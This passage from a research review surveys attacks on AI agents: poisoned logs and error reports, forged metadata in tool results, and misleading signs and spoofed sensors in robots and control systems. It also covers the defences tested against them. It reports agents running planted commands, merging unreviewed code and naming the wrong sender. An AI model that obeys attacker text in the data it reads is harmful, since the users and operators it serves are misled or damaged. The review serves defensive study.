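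To test how much the false diagnosis mattered, the team replaced it with ten standard prompt injections from public sources, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, each followed by the same kind of harmful repair. They ran each one three times on the easiest target, ReAct with GPT-4o on the social network, and none succeeded. In 54% of these runs the agent reported the log entry as malicious, and in 43% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, usually related to the flood of errors. These standard injections are a weak comparison, though, because Nasr and colleagues' search attack did much better with instructions tailored to the target.

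Injection classifiers did little to stop the false diagnosis. The team ran three of them on every line the agent received:

| Filter | Planted texts detected |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | 0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 15% |

None of the three raised a false alarm. DataSentinel had caught about half the attacks in Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, where the planted texts were instructions.

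The 90% figure comes from applications with no real fault, so the agent had only the attacker's errors to explain and no true diagnosis to weigh against the planted one. The experiment also had no engineers who might have rejected the repair. But the attacker got no feedback from the agent and could not revise the text, whereas a real attacker could try repeatedly.

### Newer models and real logging services

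*LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested eight models as cloud debugging agents. The logs were real records in Amazon's cloud, and 32 of them contained a planted command, usually presented as the documented fix for an error. Each model read each of these 32 records five times, for 160 runs per model. The models had tools for running commands and a prompt that allowed them to fix problems, but the test software intercepted the commands before they could do any harm. Ten harmless records served as a control.

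| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
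| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Llama ran dangerous commands on nearly half the harmless records, which is alarming even without an attack. Opus ran them about as often on harmless records as on poisoned ones, so the attacks may not explain its 15.6%. The attacks probably do explain Sonnet's result. On poisoned records, it recognised the planted text in 72% of runs and never copied the command, but in about a fifth of runs it came up with a different dangerous command, which it never did on harmless records. The labels are rough, since Shah used text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous and did not validate them.

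Here too, disguise affected whether attacks succeeded. In five runs each, GPT-4o always resisted one openly hostile text and always followed one that cited an invented operating procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified an attack and removed the suspicious web address from the command, but still ran the rest.

Telling the agents to report their findings and not carry out any fixes cut word-for-word execution to 30% for Llama and below 2% for every other model. An agent with these instructions can't repair anything, and it could still pass a false diagnosis to an engineer, which the test did not measure.

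The log format helped the attacks get past filters. Azure's Prompt Shield and the Protect AI classifier each caught 1 of the 32 texts, and Google's Model Armor caught none. All three detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log lines. The classifiers had learned to recognize injections in isolation but missed them among timestamps and error codes.

Sonnet 4.6 did much worse against an attack called GhostJacking, which researchers from the security firm Tenet presented at the DEF CON conference in August 2026. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's web firewall is sure to block. The firewall logs the blocked request, including the attacker's text, and an agent reads that text when someone asks it to review recent errors. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude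 Code running Sonnet 4.6.

Several differences could explain the gap between 0% and 90%. Tenet's text imitated a security scanner's findings and targeted a particular setup, while Shah used a fixed set of texts for all eight models and counted only exact copies of the planted command. Claude Code also gives the model a different prompt and tools. SC Media doesn't say how many attempts the 90% covers. A model's perfect score on a fixed set of poisoned logs is poor evidence that it will resist new ones. Neither test included a model released in the second half of 2026.

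Tenet also attacked agents that read from Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect error reports. Websites give visitors' browsers a key or an address for submitting those reports, and Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 exposed Sentry addresses. With one of these, an attacker can write an entire error report instead of a single field. In the Sentry attack, Sentry's AI agent, Seer, read the false report and repeated its suggested fix as its own finding. The coding agent Cursor trusted that finding and ran the attacker's software. Nothing Cursor read indicated that the suggestion came from a stranger.

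### Replacing outsiders' words with labels

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that removes all text that outsiders could have written, whether or not it looks suspicious. This would make an agent that summarises web pages useless. They argue that it works for operations agents because an application produces a limited range of records that its owner can list in advance, most records have enough structure to separate their fields, and the agent rarely needs a user's exact words to diagnose a fault.

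The setup happens before the agent goes into service:

1. A crawler lists the pages and forms that accept input. The operator can add any that it missed.
2. A fuzzer, the same one that AIOpsDoom uses, fills every input with a canary, a unique string that no genuine user would type.
3. AIOpsShield searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the canary, including versions with different capitals or in base64. Any field where it appears is one that outsiders can write. This is a form of taint analysis, which marks an input and follows it through a program.
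4. A language model writes a template for each affected record. For loosely structured logs, the template is a regular expression, a pattern that matches the record and picks out its fields. For strictly structured data such as JSON, ordinary code derives the template. The model names each field, and AIOpsShield marks the ones that contained the canary as untrusted.

A pattern that fits the canary may not fit an attacker's text, which could contain unusual characters. AIOpsShield therefore replaces the canary with five random strings drawn from all printable characters, and the model must write one pattern that matches every version. If the pattern fails, the model receives an error message and tries again. This stage uses no text from outsiders, so an attacker can't influence the model that writes the templates.

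Once the agent is in service, AIOpsShield checks everything the agent requests against the templates before passing it on. A failed login at the web shop would go through these stages:

| Stage | Log line |
|---|---|
| Setup | 09:21:10 error login: user CANARY is not registered, client 203.0.113.7 |
| Template | {time} error login: user {username, untrusted} is not registered, client {address} |
| Attack | 14:17:29 error login: user (false diagnosis and harmful repair) is not registered, client 203.0.113.9 |
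| Agent's view | 14:17:29 error login: user User#12 is not registered, client 203.0.113.9 |

AIOpsShield keeps the client address because the canary never appeared there. It replaces each username with the same label, such as User#12, in every record and every later session, so the agent can still tell whether 300 failed logins involved one account or 300. Engineers who need the original words can read the raw log, which AIOpsShield leaves unchanged.

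The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop. The team then repeated its attacks, and none succeeded. This is much better than any filter achieved, but the test favoured the defence. AIOpsShield had used the same crawler and fuzzer to find the fields to protect as AIOpsDoom used to attack them, so the attack was unlikely to reach a field that the defence had missed. A stronger test would use a different tool, or a person, to look for gaps.

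The team tested whether the missing text hurt agents' performance by giving Flash with GPT-4.1 twelve AIOpsLab tasks without any attack, three times each. Flash succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any harm. The twelve tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a misconfigured port and an unregistered database user, and neither depends on what a customer typed. If the web shop's checkout crashed only on discount codes with an accented letter, an agent that saw "Code#7" would have trouble finding out why.

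*SREGym* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, reports that AIOpsLab runs the programs that create its faults where an agent can find them and switch them off. An agent could then appear to fix a problem without diagnosing it.

### Missed fields and inflated counts

AIOpsShield protects only records it has a template for. The crawler may overlook an input, or a new release of the shop may log something that the old one didn't. Some text may not reach the log until long after setup, for instance if a nightly job writes customers' delivery notes to its own error log. Some telemetry is too unstructured for any template to capture. Pasquini and colleagues recommend checking the generated patterns by hand, and argue that the defender has the advantage of knowing the source code. That advantage shrinks if the application is open source.

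Operations agents also read things other than telemetry. If an agent uses its shell access to look at a database table, the customer comments in it won't match a log template and will reach the agent unchanged. The Sentry and Datadog attacks would also be difficult to stop by replacing untrusted text with labels. When an outsider can write the whole error report, the error message is untrusted too, and without it the agent would have almost nothing to diagnose.

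Even perfect labels don't stop an attacker from inflating the number of events. Suppose a real fault in the checkout produces 50 errors a minute, and an attacker sends 950 failing requests to the search page in the same minute. Search now accounts for 95% of the shop's errors, and all those records are accurate. An agent looking for the main problem might restart the search service or turn it off while the checkout stays broken. The runs with standard injections suggest that this could work, because agents that ignored the planted text usually still diagnosed the errors the attacker had caused. Steering an agent towards one particular harmful repair is probably much harder with counts alone, and AIOpsShield's tests did not measure it.

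*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a related case in which a coding agent recommends software libraries based on how often they have worked. An attacker falsely reports failures for a secure library and successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one without reading any planted sentences. The paper suggests checking whether one customer or key accounts for a disproportionate share of the reports, such as 90% of a tool's failures. This check would catch the 950 search requests if they all came from one address, but an attacker with hundreds of addresses could spread them out.

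Another approach is to accept that the agent may be misled and restrict what it can request. The security agents in *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) read network telemetry and submit a report in a fixed format. Ordinary code accepts the report only if the requested action is on an approved list, which in these experiments contained only a network block. The agents blocked the simulated attack in 13 of 18 trials. The trials did not include poisoned logs, and Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that false telemetry could still change which machines look suspicious. An attacker might therefore get an agent to block one of the company's own servers, but not to install anything on it.

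### Security analysts' assistants

Companies also use language models to help security analysts sort through alerts. These assistants have a harder problem than the web shop's agent because most of the interesting records describe an attacker's actions, often including text the attacker wrote. A single request can contain both an attempted break-in and a note meant to make the assistant overlook it.

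Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this in May 2026 with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model had to label log entries as benign, suspicious or malicious, summarise them, or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang added four kinds of text to the malicious entries: direct orders to ignore instructions, false claims to be a senior analyst, imitations of the log's own structure followed by a verdict, and orders disguised as encoded data. They combined these with four levels of defence:

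- Naive prompting put the log fields straight into the prompt.
- Structured prompting enclosed each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data.
- Sanitising added a keyword filter that removed phrases typical of injections.
- Constrained output used the tags without the keyword filter, and limited the model's answer to a fixed set of labels or sentences.

With three tasks, this makes 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 benign entries. An attack on a label succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing, and an attack on a summary succeeded if it left out the intrusion, obeyed the planted text or reached a false benign verdict. Average success rates were as follows:

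| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Structured | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Sanitised | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Constrained | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

The averages make the attacks look weaker than they were because they cover four kinds, including disguised orders, which never worked, and direct orders, which almost never did. An attacker would use the other two, false authority and imitated structure, for which the average success rate falls from about 51% with naive prompting to 24% with constrained output.

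Summaries fared worst because the model has to decide what to mention. Assigning a label means answering one narrow question, but in a summary the model can omit or downplay the intrusion without stating anything that looks like an error. Imitated structure with naive prompting succeeded in 96% of summaries, yet none of those summaries explicitly labeled the entry benign. A monitor that looked for false "benign" verdicts would have missed nearly all of them.

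Part of the gap could come from the scoring, since a summary can fail in more ways than a label can. For example, the label score ignores cases where the planted text only lowered a verdict from malicious to suspicious. But those cases stayed below 8% in every condition, so counting them wouldn't close a gap as large as the one with naive prompting. Imitated structure still succeeded in 38% of summaries constrained to fixed sentences, apparently because the planted text changed how the model read the entry before it chose a sentence.

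Some defences made particular attacks more successful. Forged claims of authority succeeded in 68% of labelling cases with naive prompting, 15% with structured prompting, and 33% when the output was also constrained. Pandey and Bhujang put their margin of error at 7 to 9 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. They suggest that these claims have more influence when the model has fewer answers to choose from. Nobody tested the keyword filter and constrained output together.

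The experiment used one model and artificial logs, and the attacker never revised the text, so the percentages may not apply to current products. The danger for summaries probably still applies, because any summary leaves something out.

AIOpsShield's labels would work poorly here. A security analyst often identifies a break-in attempt from the database commands in a web address, and replacing that address with "URL#16" would also hide the attack from the assistant. Pandey and Bhujang instead recommend showing where each field came from, requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict, and having a person review high-impact decisions. They did not test these measures.

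*Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends limiting the length of client-supplied fields, neutralising special characters and marking the result as data. It also recommends linking events using only the cloud provider's own fields, which is the only one of these measures its prototype implements. Cloudflare (2026) describes a working service in which ordinary code gathers the evidence, AI agents analyse it, and human analysts receive the agents' recommendations. Gathering evidence with code prevents a model from inventing it, but the evidence can still contain text written by an attacker.

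### The Gemini Cloud Assist flaw

Google dealt with a poisoned log in one of its own products before most of this research appeared. Gemini Cloud Assist answers questions about a customer's systems on Google Cloud and can summarise log entries. Researchers at the security firm Tenable noticed that the assistant read the raw log text, including fields that came from visitors' requests.

Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) demonstrates an attack on Gemini through poisoned logs. The attacker put instructions in a field of a request to the victim's public web service, which logged the request. When the victim asked Gemini to explain the log entry, the summary included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page. The victim didn't have to select the poisoned entry, since a general question such as why some users were having trouble could lead Gemini to it. The interface hid the planted text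 unless the victim expanded the prompt details.

The attacker needed no account and could have sent the same text to many companies at once. Tenable demonstrated only phishing, but thought an attacker should also be able to make Gemini look up a customer's cloud resources and put the results into a link, which would have sent the data to the attacker if the victim clicked it.

According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, the firm reported the flaw on December 19, 2024, and Google said on March 5, 2025 that it had fixed it. Log summaries now show a link's raw text, including the full web address, instead of a clickable link.

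This removes the easiest route to the phishing page and makes a data leak by link less likely. But it acts only on the output shown to the user, so a stranger's text can still enter the model's context and change the rest of the summary. An attacker could use that text, without any link, to make an operator blame an outage on the wrong component.

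## False sensor readings in robots, vehicles and control systems

Unlike the web shop's logs, which contained an attacker's sentences, a laser scanner or a power meter delivers only numbers, so a text filter cannot detect a false reading. A safety rule that depends on the reading can then work as designed and still allow harm. For example, a rule against driving towards people will not stop a robot from driving towards someone in a corridor that its map shows as empty.

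Spoofing means making a sensor, or the system that carries its data, report something false. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) points out that spoofing gives a false starting point to a robot that plans by prediction. The robot's later predictions can all agree with one another and still be wrong.

### RoboGuard and the map it trusts

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a two-stage guardrail for robots that use a language model to plan. First, a separate language model uses the robot's current map of regions and objects to turn general safety rules, such as not harming people, into constraints for that place. This model never receives the user's request, so a malicious prompt can't reach it. The constraints are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter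 region 3". Ordinary code then checks the proposed plan against the constraints and replaces the plan if it violates them.

The RoboGuard guardrail was tested against RoboPAIR, a program that writes jailbreak prompts. In simulation, harmful plans got through 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see its internal state and adapt to it. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard. With it, none succeeded and the robot still completed its ten safe tasks.

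These attackers could only type to the robot, and its map was accurate. RoboGuard's final plan is proven to meet the constraints, but the constraints depend on the map. In one hardware run, the planner was ordered to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard set no constraint at first because the map contained nobody, and added one once the robot's sensors had found someone. If an attacker had kept that person off the map, RoboGuard would never have added the constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause failures, and say that preventing them requires separate safeguards for perception.

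### False scans

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested how a language model responds to false distance readings in a simulated robot. The robot used ROS 2, common robotics software in which components exchange messages on named channels. Its laser scanner (LiDAR) supplied 360 distances. Ordinary code reduced them to "clear" or "close" in eight directions and put the result in the model's system prompt. The attacker had access to the robot's internal network and published false scans ten times a second.

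DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model in this part of the study, did what the attacker wanted in all 90 runs. It turned away from an obstacle that didn't exist. It stopped when every direction looked blocked, and also when seven directions looked blocked but the way ahead was clear. The robot's filter for planted instructions checked only user messages, not the scans.

Dorzhiev says the 100% success rate should be expected from a controller that never cross-checks its sensors. A robot that stops when its scanner reports obstacles on all sides is behaving correctly. The same attacker could also have sent commands straight to the motors, but false scans are harder to notice because the robot appears in the logs to be responding sensibly to obstacles.

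### Signs that a robot reads as commands

A camera that photographs a misleading sign has recorded the scene correctly. The error occurs when a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, treats a stranger's words on the sign as guidance. A second camera wouldn't help, because it would record the same sign.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) varied the wording and appearance of signs to find ones that would work across many views of a scene. They attacked models that chose a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, looked for a police car from the air, or drove a car. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's preferred answer on images not used in the search.

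| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

In a flight simulator, the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. When there was a sign on the other, debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs. The team also photographed printed signs from a small robotic car while another vehicle blocked its path. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in about 90% of these cases, compared with 4% without a sign.

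In its explanations, GPT-4o noted the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving was safe. This failure differs from one caused by a false scan because the model had correct information about its surroundings but gave too much weight to text from an unknown source.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 20 printed notes. They placed each note on a table where a robot arm was meant to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. The models planned from photographs, and the arm did not carry out the plans. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57–80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the operator had worded the task, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked.

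Explaining the sorting rule in the operator's command made the models more vulnerable to notes that tried to redefine it. These notes never worked when the command left the rule out, but they succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini when the command included it, apparently because there was then a rule to overwrite.

The team then tried three defences. The figures are attack success rates over 1,800 trials per model for each row:

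| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Prompt says to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the model checks the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Software masks all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Masking removes the attack before it reaches the model, but it would also hide the label on a medicine bottle. The team didn't adapt its notes to the defences. When the command stated the sorting rule, GPT-4o obeyed two of the notes every time, even with the warning in its prompt. All three models are older than the best ones available in late 2026.

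Burbano and colleagues tested no defences, but they argue that robots in public places can't ignore text or accept instructions only from authenticated people. For example, a self-driving car has to obey a road worker's sign, even though it can't know the worker in advance.

### What a residual check can detect

Control engineers had a way to catch bad readings long before language models. Suppose a control centre has m meter readings, z, and wants to estimate n unknown quantities, x, such as the voltage angles across a power grid. In the simplest model,

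z = Hx + e

where each row of the matrix H gives what one meter should read for a given state of the grid, and e is ordinary measurement error. The centre finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the fitted state can't explain. If the length of the residual exceeds a threshold τ, the centre concludes that some readings are bad.

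Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can get past this check. The attacker adds an offset a to the readings, choosing a = Hc for some false change c in the state. The fitted state then shifts by exactly c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the old residual, so readings that passed the check before will still pass, however large c is.

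For example, suppose two thermometers are in the same tank, and the true temperature is 50 degrees. H is a column of two ones because both thermometers should read the same value. If an attacker raises one reading to 60, the best fit is 55 and the residuals are −5 and +5, with a combined length of about 7.1. A threshold of 3 would catch this, although the check doesn't identify which thermometer is wrong. If the attacker raises both readings to 60, the best fit is 60 and the residual is zero. A controller that turns off the heater above 55 degrees would then turn it off by mistake.

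An attacker can also make small changes to one thermometer without being detected. Changing its reading by d produces a residual of length d/√2, so with a threshold of 3, the attacker can shift the reading by about 4.2 degrees and the estimate by about 2.1 degrees.

The same algebra shows why some sensors need protection. Let H_P contain the rows of H for meters that the attacker can't alter. A hidden attack must leave those readings unchanged, so it needs a non-zero c for which

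H_P c = 0

With fewer than n protected meters, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so such a c always exists. If the operator protects n meters whose readings determine the whole state, the only solution is c = 0, and no hidden attack of this form is possible. In the tank, n is 1, so one protected thermometer is enough to reveal a large shift in the other. Adding thermometers that the attacker can also alter wouldn't help, because the attacker could make them all read 60 and they would still agree.

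An attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find a hidden attack, because only n − 1 remain out of reach, but far fewer are often enough. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, for which the formula gives 824. An attacker free to choose the easiest targets needed only 4, and in most cases 10 were enough to put a specific error into one chosen quantity. Each meter depends on only a few nearby parts of the grid, so an attacker can keep a local error consistent without changing distant readings.

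The attacker must know H and be able to alter the chosen meters, which the paper acknowledges is difficult. The experiments used only simulations and a simplified, linear model of power flow.

### Checking a robot's camera against its joints

A robot arm's joint sensors measure its position without the camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses these sensors to detect adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that disrupt a model's vision without containing any words. The defended models turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. An attacker can design a patch on a public model and use it against a private version adapted for other tasks.

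These patches tend to distort where the model perceives the robot's own arm. The defence calculates where the arm should appear in the image from the joint readings, the arm's dimensions and the camera's position. It then finds which parts of the image the model represents as "robot", and measures the mismatch as

D = √( Σ π_k d_k² )

where π_k is the share of the model's "robot" signal in image region k, and d_k is the distance from that region to the nearest place where the arm should be. If D is too large, the defence hides the regions that contribute most to the mismatch until D falls below the threshold.

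In one set of simulated tasks, the OpenVLA model succeeded 78% of the time without an attack and at most 6% under any of eight attacks. With the defence, it succeeded in 58–69% of attacked trials. In a test of one patch on a real arm, the arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without the patch, 5 of 20 with it, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

In simulation, the team also gave an attacker full knowledge of the check. Patches that avoided detection did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but the attacker adapted only one kind of patch on one set of tasks, and the hardware test had no adaptive attacker. Wang and colleagues note that the check would miss a patch that changed the model's perception of the duck but not of the arm, which could happen.

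The joint sensors play the same role as the protected thermometer, so the check fails if an attacker can falsify them too. False joint readings affect some models' control of the arm more than others. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) added random errors of 5 cm and 8 degrees to the reported position of several simulated robots. X-VLA's success rate fell by about 20 percentage points, but NORA and MolmoAct were unaffected because they never receive the position readings. False joint readings couldn't steer those two models directly, but they could still mislead a check that relies on the joint sensors.

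### Signed readings and physical limits

Dorzhiev's attack worked because ROS 2 accepts messages from any program on the network by default. Its optional security features require senders to prove their identity, which would have kept an unauthorised program from publishing scans. Dorzhiev recommends these features but did not test them.

Authentication also matters when the language model runs on a remote server. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an attack in which someone intercepts and alters a robot's sensor data on its way to the model. To guard against this, a sensor can use a secret key to compute a code from each reading and a counter. The receiver checks the code to detect changes and the counter to detect old readings that someone has resent.

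A valid code shows where a reading came from, but the reading may still be false. If someone holds a flame under the tank's thermometer, the thermometer will attach a valid code to a temperature higher than the tank's.

Physical plausibility limits can catch some false readings. Suppose all of a robot's distance readings drop from 3.5 metres to 0.3, the values in Dorzhiev's simulation, between two scans a tenth of a second apart. The walls would have to close in at 32 metres per second, so a limit on the rate of change would reject the new scan. But an attacker could move the false walls in at 1 metre per second and get the same result in 3.2 seconds. Dorzhiev did not test such a limit.

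### A simple controller that takes over

Another approach, the Simplex architecture, lets a complex controller run the machine until a monitor detects danger and switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe under stated conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting what the complex controller may do without having to verify it.

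Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, added a safety layer of this kind to a learned driving model in a simulator. The layer uses geometry to find obstacles in LiDAR data. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always brake in time for a stationary obstacle.

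The team imitated a driver that misses an obstacle by recording the model's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle in the lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. With the layer on, the car never finished the route because the layer braked it to a stop, which ended the test.

The paper also proves that the safety layer must not use data from an earlier processing step that feeds the detector it checks. If it does, and both that step and the learned detector are faulty, the planner fails with probability f₁f₃. Here f₁ is the chance that the detector's fault reaches the planner, and f₃ is the chance that the shared step's fault corrupts the safety layer. Without the shared step, the probability of failure is zero. These formulas treat faults as random, but an attacker who controls the shared step would try to make both f₁ and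 f₃ equal to 1.

In this car, the LiDAR feeds both the learned driver and the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues assume that the LiDAR works correctly and explicitly exclude corrupted signals, so their guarantee applies when the driver misreads an accurate scan, but not when the scan is wrong.

Simplex controllers have also run on hardware. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses several backup controllers, each able to recover from a different range of situations. The system kept a wheeled robot within 1 metre of its path in three runs. A monitor like this relies on position data, so a spoofed position could make it switch to a backup too late. Neither this work nor the other robot studies reported results from robots in everyday service.

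A fallback controller can also help an attacker who wants to stop the machine. False obstacles would make Bansal and colleagues' safety layer brake, just as they stopped Dorzhiev's robot. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

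## Forged metadata inside tool results

An agent that reads email or web pages can go wrong even when its tools, unlike a spoofed sensor, report everything accurately, because the model may misjudge where one part of a tool's result ends and the next begins. An attacker can exploit this to pass off their own text as a trusted record. Choi and colleagues named this attack agent data injection in July 2026.

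### Trusted and untrusted parts of one result

Choi and colleagues write the data an agent reads as

D = (D_T, D_U)

D_T is trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates, and D_U is untrusted data. In an email, D_T includes the sender's address and the field names ("sender", "subject"), while the body belongs to D_U. On a web page, D_T includes the identifiers that the agent's software assigns to buttons. D_T also includes the agent's record of its tool calls and their results. "Trusted" here means only that the attacker can't write the data directly. The paper assumes that the mail service reports senders correctly, so ordinary email spoofing is a separate problem.

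Let I be the instructions (the system prompt and the user's request) and D_A the attacker's text, and let || mean that one text is embedded in another. The attacker can add text only to D_U. A planted instruction succeeds if the model behaves almost as if that text had been part of the instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U || D_A)) ≈ LLM(I || D_A, (D_T, D_U))

Agent data injection succeeds if the model behaves almost as if the text had been part of the trusted data:

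LLM(I, (D_T, D_U || D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T || D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker has the same access in both cases. On the right, a planted instruction changes I and gives the agent a new task, while forged data does not change I. Training methods such as SecAlign and OpenAI's instruction hierarchy teach a model not to treat D as I. They don't teach it to distinguish between parts of D, so they give it no reason to doubt a forged sender.

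In the poisoned logs described earlier, the false diagnosis was in a username field, and the agent accepted it. Agent data injection could instead make the same diagnosis appear to come from a field that customers can't write to.

### One email that looks like two

Suppose a stranger emails the manager of the web shop. The second half of the message copies the mail tool's format so that it looks like a separate email from the manager's colleague Alice, saying that Friday's team lunch starts at one. The manager then asks the agent what time Alice said lunch starts.

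| | What the mail tool returned | How the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | One | Two |
| Senders | The stranger | The stranger and Alice |
| Source of the lunch time | The stranger's message | Alice's message |

The agent answers "one o'clock". It has done exactly what the manager asked, and no sentence in the email told it to do anything.

An ordinary program would not mistake forged metadata in an email's body for real metadata. JSON, a common format for tool results, encloses each piece of text in quotation marks. If the body contains a quotation mark, the tool escapes it by putting a backslash in front to show that it is part of the text. A parser, the program that reads JSON, follows a fixed grammar and never treats an escaped mark as the end of the body. SQL injection has to get past the same kind of parser, so it works only if the attacker's characters match the real boundaries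 exactly, and escaping prevents that.

A language model recognizes the edges of a record by what they usually look like in the examples it learned from, not by a fixed grammar. An escaped quotation mark followed by something like a field name therefore still looks like an edge to the model. Choi and colleagues call these imitations "probabilistic delimiters", where a delimiter is a character that separates one part of the data from another.

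Crude imitations can succeed. In JSON attacks on GPT-5.2, escaped quotation marks worked 41.8% of the time, and other substitutes, including dollar signs in place of quotation marks, worked 35.8–43.3% of the time. Accuracy mattered more on web pages, where exact copies of the page format succeeded every time and inexact ones 20.0–53.3% of the time. Escaping a short list of dangerous characters therefore can't solve the problem, because characters that aren't on the list may also work.

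The forgery's overall structure had a larger effect in JSON. Across six models, a complete fake record succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time, while fake fields that didn't form a valid record succeeded 11.8–20.0%.

### Tests on six models

The team built 157 test cases. Of these, 112 used JSON records such as calendar events, emails and comments on software projects, mostly taken from real services with personal details removed. The other 45 used artificial web pages. Each model had to answer a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data.

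| Model | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models could usually read these formats, answering 81–85% of the JSON questions and 98–100% of the web questions correctly. Real web agents don't escape the delimiters in their page summaries, so the web attacks could copy them exactly. This probably explains much of the difference between the columns.

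The models' JSON results are too close to rank them with so few cases. On web pages, the larger Claude and Gemini models resisted better than the smaller ones, but GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5-mini. Every web figure is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that they came from a small number of distinct attacks. Newer models have since replaced all six.

All these tests assume that the attacker knows the format in which the agent receives its data. If the software runs on the user's computer, an attacker can usually learn the format by reading the code or watching the output. Some formats exist only on the model provider's servers, and Choi and colleagues had to jailbreak the models to recover those. This is the hardest part of the attack, and they acknowledge that a jailbreak may fail.

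### Products and vendors' responses

The team also attacked working products, using only text that an ordinary user could post or send:

| Product | What the attacker could write | What the agent got wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | A product review | Which button an identifier belonged to | Clicked "Buy Now" while summarising reviews |
| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | A comment on a software issue | Who had suggested a fix | Ran a stranger's command as the maintainer's |
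| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The description of a proposed code change | Whether it had already read the code | Merged malicious code it had never reviewed |
| ChatGPT and Claude, connected to email | An email's body | Who had sent a message | Named the wrong sender |
| Claude Code, connected to Slack | A chat message | Who had posted it | Attributed it to the channel's administrator |

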